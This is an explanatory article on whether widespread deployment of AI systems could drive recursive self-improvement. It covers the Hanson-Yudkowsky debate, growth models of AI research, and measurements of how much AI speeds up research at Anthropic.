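# Recursive self-improvement through widespread deployment of AI systems

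## The claim and the steps in it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. People may still do part of the work. In the oldest version of the idea, one machine redesigns itself. In the version that concerns widespread deployment, many AI systems working across companies, laboratories and countries together speed up the development of their successors. They do research, gather experience, earn money, help make computer hardware, and pass improvements from one developer to another. Some people who expect this also expect it to shift power between states fast enough to cause conflict. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

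### How developers build, use and replace a model

An AI model now in general use consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer starts with random parameters, has the model predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. More training follows, much of it on problems where software can score the model's attempts, such as programming exercises.

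All of this takes compute, the computing power developers use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. More training compute generally increases a model's capability, or what it can do, which developers usually measure by its scores on sets of tasks. Better methods raise capability too. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so efficiency triples when a new method matches last year's score with a third of the compute.

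Deployment means putting the finished system to real work, either for outside customers or inside the company that made it. Use inside the company is called internal deployment, and it often starts before anyone outside has access. The system's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. A model can use what it reads during a session, but it does not carry a lasting skill into the next one. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills from work after the initial training. Because models have lacked this ability, progress has come mainly from replacing them. The developer tries out changes on small models, trains a successor with the changes that worked, and moves users over to it.

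*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how much of the company's development work its Claude models now do, shows how quickly the models have improved. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding half the time. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks a year after that. Each figure is for a new model, so the question is how much the earlier models helped develop the later ones.

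If deployed AI systems contribute to improvements in AI, there is a feedback loop in which better AI leads, through one or more steps, to still better AI. The generation time is the time from one improvement in AI to the next improvement it makes possible. A loop that runs through a few lines of training code may have a generation time of days, while one that runs through a new chip factory will take years.

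### One machine, one project or a whole economy

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now covers any rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by AI's own contribution to AI development.

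The step from Good's premises to a better machine is hard to fault, but the premises do not establish an explosion because they leave open how much better each machine is than the last, how long it takes to build, and what it costs. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The improvements continue forever, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The argument also applies only once a machine surpasses everyone at everything, whereas the claim about deployment begins with systems that help with some of the work and are still poor at the rest.

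In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over those missing quantities in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that a single system would improve within weeks or hours and leave everything else far behind. He reasoned that writing and science had improved what people could do with their brains but had not changed the brain itself, and that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking procedures would remove that limit.

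Yudkowsky compared the result to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small difference in the strength of the loop determines whether the reaction grows or dies away. If each neutron sets off 0.9994 others, the reaction shrinks to about a quarter of one percent of its starting size after ten thousand rounds. If each sets off 1.0006, it grows about four hundredfold over the same period. The two reactions would be hard to tell apart in the first few rounds.

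Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another, keep the gains to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. Hanson used a real case to consider whether such a plan could persuade an investor. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of mutually improving tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart had foreseen the future of the field more clearly than almost anyone, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson explained this by saying that a good tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's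 feedback loop had been too weak because better software did not improve the team's brains.

The two then disagreed about whether improvements would stay where they were made. Yudkowsky thought they would, because AI programs of the time had such different designs that it was easier to have a new program learn from raw data than to buy ready-made knowledge for it. Likewise, he thought an AI would find it far easier to modify its own code than to sell the modification to a system with a different design. Hanson answered that young technologies usually come in many different designs and then converge, and that groups with common standards, who can copy one another's improvements, tend to beat loners who start from scratch.

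The closest precursor to the claim about widespread deployment is a passage in which Yudkowsky tried to state Hanson's view in order to reject it. In this view, many diverse AIs, each at or above human level only in its own field, would trade knowledge and skills. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve as a whole, though none could do so alone, and the gains would spread through a worldwide network of customers and suppliers. Yudkowsky offered this as a guess, and noted that Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains to arrive before AI of this kind.

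Events so far have favored Hanson's view on locality. Yudkowsky's argument relied on developers having incompatible designs, but according to Anthropic all current frontier models use one basic design, the Transformer. The question remains open because two models with the same design still cannot simply exchange parameters. Improvements spread instead through published methods, model outputs, and whole models that others can download. How far these close the gap between a leader and its followers is an empirical question.

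The dispute over speed is less settled. Yudkowsky asked what happens if computing power doubles every eighteen months with human researchers and computers then take over the research. Taken literally, this means each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next, so the doublings take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and infinitely many fit into three years. Hanson objected that anyone can get this result by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies dozens of such loops run at once, and they usually add up to steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Steady growth can still be fast by everyday standards. In Hanson's own forecasts, the world economy doubles about once a month after the next jump.

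Spreading the process out would not by itself make it safe. Yudkowsky granted, for argument's sake, a world in which AIs freely trade improvements, and pointed out that human brains could not adopt any of them. People would be "like a country that no one can invest in". Whether improvement is local, fast or dangerous are three separate questions, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

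### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Both sides of the 2008 debate spoke mostly of AIs as individuals that learn, trade and rewrite themselves. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, dropped that assumption. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of AI services, systems that each perform some kind of task, and observes that AI research is itself a collection of tasks that developers can automate one by one. Each automated task makes it quicker to build the tools that automate others, and the range of services grows until it includes the development of new services. This process improves a common stock of methods and tools. No component of that stock needs the goal of improving itself or the ability to alter itself, so Drexler wrote of recursive technology improvement. At the conference EA Global (2018), he had described an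 AI technology base that advances "at AI speed" as developers use each new technique in the next round of work.

Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example from before the current AI boom. To train a neural network, a program must work out how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each new family of models, which was slow and led to many mistakes. Software packages such as Theano then automated the derivations, so far more people could try far more designs. Theano was not a self-improving mind, but it helped to produce the systems that now write research code. Drexler also cautions that relieving one bottleneck brings only incremental change, and that revolutionary change would require relieving all of them.

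In Drexler's description, feedback can begin long before any machine surpasses people at everything, which is where Good's argument starts. The description does not give the quantities needed to tell whether improvement would be gradual or explosive. Drexler's network of services could also run entirely inside one company, unlike Hanson's economy, which had many owners. Drexler listed several risks of the arrangement, including that it could empower bad actors and make dangerous autonomous agents easier to build.

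The services picture also affects what counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says this has not happened yet. It says Claude can now match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people are still much better at choosing what to work on. On the broader definition, which lets people do part of the work, recursive self-improvement is under way. People who agree on all the facts about a laboratory can therefore disagree about whether it has begun there, so it helps to check which definition a forecast uses before disputing it.

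In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel used the phrase "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" for a future in which AIs work throughout the economy, learn on the job as people do, and pool what all their copies learn. Patel thought this could happen even if AI models never become able to rapidly build smarter successors through software research alone.

### Five channels

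Patel's phrase covers one route from deployment back to better AI, and there are others.

- Research labour: AI systems write code, run experiments and propose ideas for their successors, and the factor by which this help raises the amount of research that people get done is the research uplift.
- Learning from use: systems at work leave a record of what succeeded and what failed, which developers can use to train the next model and which a model capable of continual learning could absorb for itself.
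- Revenue: customers' payments, and the investment that follows them, buy more compute and more staff.
- Hardware: AI helps engineers to design chips, manufacture them and build data centres, so that later models have more or cheaper compute.
- Transfer between developers: one developer's advance reaches others through publications, through staff who change jobs, through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

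Some of the channels depend on wide use more than others. A company that kept its best model to itself would still get the model's research labour, but it would learn only from its own staff's use and earn nothing from customers. Evidence that AI speeds up work inside one laboratory is therefore evidence about internal deployment, and is little help in estimating what millions of outside users add.

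### Four steps

The whole claim breaks into four steps, each of which presupposes something about the ones before it.

1. Deployment feeds AI development. Through at least one channel, AI systems at work make later systems better, or bring them sooner, than would otherwise have happened.
2. The loops are strong enough to accelerate AI progress. Each round of improvement has to shorten or enlarge the next one, after allowing for ideas that get harder to find and for work that AI does not speed up.
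3. The gains shift power quickly and unevenly. Some states or companies must pull ahead faster than others can copy, buy or build the same abilities, and the lead must be worth something in military or economic terms.
4. The shift destabilises relations between states. Governments must respond to it, or to the fear of it, in ways that make conflict more likely.

The second step has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, AI adds to a speed-up that also depends on growing budgets, more staff and more chips. In the strong form, called self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps getting faster even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Which form holds depends largely on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more research labour yields 0.3 percent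 more research, for example, the elasticity is 0.3. The exact condition for acceleration combines several elasticities.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that evidence for one step in a chain of events does not automatically support the whole chain. They were discussing a different chain, but the point applies equally to this one. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the first step, and gives each later step an even chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the probability of all four at about 12 percent. That figure does not cover shorter routes to conflict. A country might gain a decisive lead from a single large improvement without any acceleration, or a government might act on a rival's expected lead that never materialises. A low probability for the second step therefore lowers the risk of conflict over AI but does not remove it.

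Suppose that a new model takes sixteen months to build, and that AI makes half of the work eight times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, which is mostly waiting for experiments and human review. The project now takes nine months, eight for the unchanged half and one for the rest, so deploying AI has sped up development. If the automated half becomes eight times faster again, the project still takes more than eight months. The second eightfold speedup saves less than one month, compared with seven for the first, so the feedback from deployment to development is weakening. Anthropic describes a mild case of this at the company, where human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. If rival developers abroad can buy the same tools, their projects shorten by the same amount and nobody's relative position changes, so governments have no shift in power to react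 to.

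## Testing whether AI progress feeds on itself

AI development can get faster for years without feeding on itself. Developers have been hiring quickly and buying far more compute every year, which would speed up research even if AI contributed nothing. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, researchers have to assume that staffing and compute stay fixed, then work out whether the progress already made would be enough to make the next round faster. Economists' standard model of research suits this question, and most recent work on AI adapts it.

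### When ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Its central equation, in the notation of Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency as A. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) sets how much each researcher gets done. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers working at once make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas.

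The last symbol, β (beta), measures how quickly easy ideas run out. AI research has already used some up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data collected on the web, an improvement developers can find only once. If β is above zero, a fixed staff can't keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever, as it could if β were zero.

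If β = 0.6, the exponent on A is 0.4. This exponent is an elasticity, meaning that when A is 1 percent higher, improvements come 0.4 percent faster. Once A has doubled, improvements come about 1.3 times as fast, but the staff needs twice as much improvement to double A again. If the first doubling took a year, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years. Cunningham and colleagues note that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required an ever-larger research effort.

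Fast growth is therefore weak evidence that AI progress feeds on itself. In Jones's equation, research labour that grows at a steady rate produces technology that grows at λ/β times that rate. If λ and β are equal, a laboratory that triples its research effort every year also triples its algorithmic efficiency every year. The real figures are similar. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training was tripling annually, while staff at the leading laboratories was growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips a little over threefold. The equation can reproduce that pace without any contribution from AI.

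### Adding AI to the equation

Cunningham and colleagues add two links to Jones's model. The first makes AI capability depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. The second makes further algorithmic improvements depend on AI capability as well as human researchers. Better algorithms therefore lead to more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency brings 0.5 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability makes algorithmic research 0.8 percent faster. Then 1 percent more efficiency speeds up research by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percent by this route. Jones's direct effect still applies, and in this example it is also 0.4. Both effects act on the speed of research, so they add up to 0.8.

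The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. If A rises by 1 percent and dA/dt rises by only 0.8 percent, the growth rate falls. If both rise by 1 percent, the growth rate stays constant. If dA/dt rises by more than 1 percent, each improvement in A raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating even if people and compute stay fixed.

Suppose AI becomes more useful in research, so that 1 percent more capability makes algorithmic research 1.4 percent faster instead of 0.8. The total becomes 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 percent longer than the one before when the total is 0.8, and about 7 percent less time when it is 1.1. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the second takes nearly fourteen months at 0.8 and just over eleven at 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data.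 The tenth takes three and a half years at 0.8 and about six months at 1.1.

Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after about fifteen years, just as infinitely many of Yudkowsky's doublings fit into three years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite, and expects some limit outside the model to apply first. Ord also shows that this kind of growth is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

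Several quantities can build up together, for example when revenue buys chips or developers learn from one another. A matrix of elasticities then replaces the single sum, but the threshold for their combined strength is still 1.

An older version of the test is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality (80,000 Hours, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*). Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and others start from the point at which AI does all the research. An algorithm that lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers then doubles the research labour by itself, and the condition simplifies to λ/β > 1, where λ/β is the return to research.

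Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research from historical data in three areas of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that at returns like these, each doubling after full automation would take about 76 percent as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. The margins of error on Ho and Whitfill's estimates are wide, and for two of the three areas they extend well below 1.

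### A faster pace can still fizzle

A measured speed-up caused by AI does not by itself show that AI progress feeds on itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The earlier example with a total of 0.8 shows how little a doubled pace implies about the future. If doubling algorithmic efficiency takes a year and new coding tools then double everyone's output once, the next doubling takes six months. Progress then slows as before, with each doubling taking 15 percent longer than the last, but five doublings and more than three years pass before one again takes a full year. Anyone who measured the pace during that time would find it faster than before and would be right to credit AI, even though the system fails the test throughout.

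Better evidence would be AI progress that kept accelerating while staff and compute stayed constant. No leading laboratory will stop hiring and buying chips to run this test, so researchers have to infer the answer from separate estimates.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition for a laboratory where AI does only part of the work. The product of three factors must exceed 1: the return to research, how much research effort responds to capability, and how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

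Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that the index can keep rising after models reach the top scores on many single benchmarks. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency also raises the score by about 6.5 points.

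The estimate of the return to research is based on Jones's model, in which the return under steady progress equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate assumes that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1.

The paper has almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so it calculates how large the response would have to be for AI progress to feed on itself. The response multiplied by 1 × 6.5 must exceed 1, so the response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

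The 9 percent figure is estimated from past gains. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had meanwhile surveyed its staff for the system card (the technical report a developer issues with a model) of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity rises fourfold over 16 points, each point multiplies it by 1.09. To meet the 15 percent threshold, productivity would have needed to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

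Nine percent is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only the work of people. A laboratory's output depends on experiments too, and those don't run faster when engineers write code faster. Even if the figure is right, the loop has only a little over half the strength it needs.

### How far the answer moves

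METR (2026), written by two of the paper's coauthors, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The return to research, which the calculation sets to 1, shows why. Tadepalli lists several published estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and Ho and Whitfill's for computer vision and language models, and adds a new one. The estimates use different measures of efficiency and effort, so the comparison is rough, but replacing the 1 with each of them gives the following bars.

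| Basis of the estimate | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 1.00 | 15% |
| Tadepalli's estimate for AI | 1.07 | 14% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 12% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 8% |

The 9 percent estimate passes the test with the highest return, but that return may well be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress that researchers credited to better algorithms may have come from scale. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, and including them would raise the return.

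The bar depends most on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development together. If their other values are kept, the bar is 42 percent per point at the lower estimate and 7 percent at the higher one. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the return to research is below 1 and the bar is above 15 percent.

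The estimate to compare with the bar is no more certain. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. Over the same 16 points, that increase is less than 3 percent per point. But the starting point could be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume. METR (2026) reports that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent in its early 2025 trial. A rise from that level to fourfold would be about 10 percent per point.

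An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, which may matter more than the choice of survey. Suppose AI had raised productivity by a quarter after the first eight points and to four times its original level after all 16. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last eight points would have added nearly 16 percent, which is about what the test requires. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calibration is therefore fair evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the newest models.

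### Bottlenecks

The elasticities in the test can also fall over time. In the invented example, the total exceeds 1 only while 1 percent more capability speeds up research by more than 1.2 percent. If a shortage of some other input pushes that speedup below 1.2 percent, the acceleration stops sustaining itself.

The most familiar bottleneck is a shortage of human researchers. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, the supply of AI workers is unlimited, and the human researchers all move to the other half. If progress needs every task in fixed proportion, output can at most double. If extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, to the degree that Tadepalli assumes, output can rise to at most about six times its original level. Once AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, these limits rise to ten times and about 370 times the original output. So acceleration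 could still sustain itself while humans do some of the work, as long as their share of the tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates that the remaining human work is probably shrinking fast enough, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, in human working time. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But as AI takes on more tasks, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more work, so AI must also become able to do the same work with less compute. The return on those efficiency improvements is the 1.07 in the table, barely above the threshold. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. This is compatible with the 9 percent estimate because Cunningham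 and colleagues measured how strong the loop has been, while Tadepalli worked out where it leads if automation continues on trend.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments use, which may be the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. In their main analysis, labour replaces compute easily, so compute need not hold back an acceleration. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour could hardly replace compute at all. Which analysis is right depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Researchers can already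 extrapolate some findings this way, but nobody knows how much AI could improve their ability to do so.

Training compute raises a related problem, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. The Transformer, for example, brings relatively small gains in small runs. If training compute is fixed, AI researchers might find improvements they can't use. As a partial answer, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers have looked for algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to have them, and that they would look for other kinds under a fixed limit.

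Data is scarcer in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that software verifies as correct. Much of AI research also allows this, since an agent can change some code and measure the effect. In biology, feedback is often slower and more expensive.

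Finally, AI may be good at finding only some improvements, and those may run out. If a piece of low-level code already gets half the possible speed out of a chip, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found the first gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, and the returns fell much faster than those on human labour. A loop that depends on such gains speeds up progress for a while and then slows down. However, the two authors who wrote for METR do not consider the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

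### Narrow and broad capability

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single number, but the loop depends only on the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability and distinguish it from broad capability, which makes AI valuable in the rest of the economy. An AI system could become excellent at raising its successors' scores on AI research benchmarks and remain mediocre at running a clinic or negotiating a contract.

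In that case the test needs an extra term. Suppose the narrow loop has a total strength of 1.1, so that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 0.1 percent with each 1 percent of progress. Suppose also that the effect of better algorithms on broad capability weakens by 0.3 percent with each 1 percent of progress, perhaps because practical work offers too little training data. The growth rate of broad capability, which covers the abilities most employers want, then falls by 0.2 percent with each 1 percent of progress, even though algorithms are improving faster and faster.

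Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect the largest gains on tasks that software can check, such as programming, games and mathematics. The 15 percent bar is based on an index of benchmark scores, so clearing it would not show how much of the gain carried over to messier work.

Even broad gains can take a long time to reach the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be very high for a rich country.

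The gap between narrow and broad capability could also close quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while optimizing for benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model during deployment. Such an algorithm would be useful in almost any job.

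## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

Developers' use of their own models is the best measured of the five channels, because the company using a model also records what its engineers produce and how good its next model is. Some of these records show how much of the work AI does or how much faster people work with it, but the claim about acceleration is about how much faster the models improve. Anthropic's figures for 2026 range from about 2 times to 45 times, depending on which of these they measure.

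### Counting code

Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A share like this can rise without anyone getting more done. For example, an engineer who still writes 100 useful lines a day would reach 90 percent by letting an AI agent add 900 lines of unneeded tests and tools. The share also can't rise much further, however much the models improve.

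In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any error in how Claude judges its own role affects the result. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't measure how much time people saved, because the work Claude leads may be the work that would have taken people the least time.

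Code output per engineer at least measures a change in quantity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to the securities filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures were calculated the same way, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, but Anthropic's research is very unlikely to have grown that much.

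### What eight times the code is worth

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure would mean for research. Kwa assumes that before AI a researcher spent half the time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and that AI helps only with the code. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is:

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

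The amount of other work stays the same, so eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.83. This multiplier is the research uplift, which means that AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.83 times faster at everything.

Taking the square root makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is near 0 if every program needs a new idea to test, because extra code is then nearly useless without more ideas. It is well above 1 if researchers can test many weak ideas by brute force, because code can then replace some of the thinking.

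Kwa tried elasticities from 0.3 to 3, and the uplift stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. It varies little because researchers change how they divide their time. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would cut coding to 17 percent of their time and put the saved hours into other research. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83 percent of their time coding, and AI would need to make each hour only about five times as productive.

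This stability is a lucky property of the number eight, as Kwa points out, because the two effects cancel when code output has risen about 7.4 times. They don't cancel at 45. Kwa's formulas, with the same assumption about time, give these results for the two figures:

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if code output rises 8 times | Uplift if it rises 45 times | Coding speedup per hour needed for 45 times |
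|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 |

A 550-fold speedup is hard to believe, which counts against the first row. The other two rows still differ by almost a factor of two, so research uplift can be estimated much less precisely from the newer, more dramatic figure than from the older one.

Kwa then lowers the 2.83 estimate for several reasons. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code where a mistake ruins a large experiment, and adjusting for this reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines of code for the same task. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers also build things they would never have written by hand, and some may code more because it has become fun. Kwa's final estimate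 is about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree. One replied that if AI code is one and a half times as long as it needs to be, and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Kwa's best answer is that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise. This answer is weaker against the objection about low-value code, because such code becomes more tempting to produce as it takes less effort.

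Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and on compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Capability also grows with training compute, so faster research speeds up only part of progress. The figures that Cotra (2026) uses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* imply that half to two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms. If eight times as much code makes research 1.7 times as fast, capability would then rise only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

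### Asking people and timing them

Asking staff directly how much AI speeds up their research avoids having to estimate it from gains in coding. The fourfold gain in the previous section came from Anthropic's survey of March 2026. In October, staff answered informal polls on the company's chat system with emoji reactions, and their average estimate for the most capable internal model was about twelvefold.

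People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed open-source developers down, but they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. Another source of error is work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. Someone who builds a chart viewer in one hour instead of twenty feels twenty times faster, but would never have spent twenty hours on it. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of model use gave little evidence about overall risk, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

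A controlled trial measures how long tasks take instead of relying on people's estimates. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task and compared the times. The result is now out of date, because the developers had early 2025 tools and many had little practice with them. It remains the best evidence of how inaccurate self-reports can be.

METR gathered new data on developers in 2026, but it could no longer run the same kind of trial because developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. Any trial that went ahead would also underestimate the speedup, since the developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away or to hold back the tasks where it helps most. METR instead relied on surveys, such as the one in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work about twice as valuable.

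### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Benchmark trends come closest to measuring the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to explain such a trend from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

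The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the way METR built the scale (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The scale depends on assumptions about how much harder one benchmark is than another, and different assumptions can stretch or compress the top of the scale, where the newest models are. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

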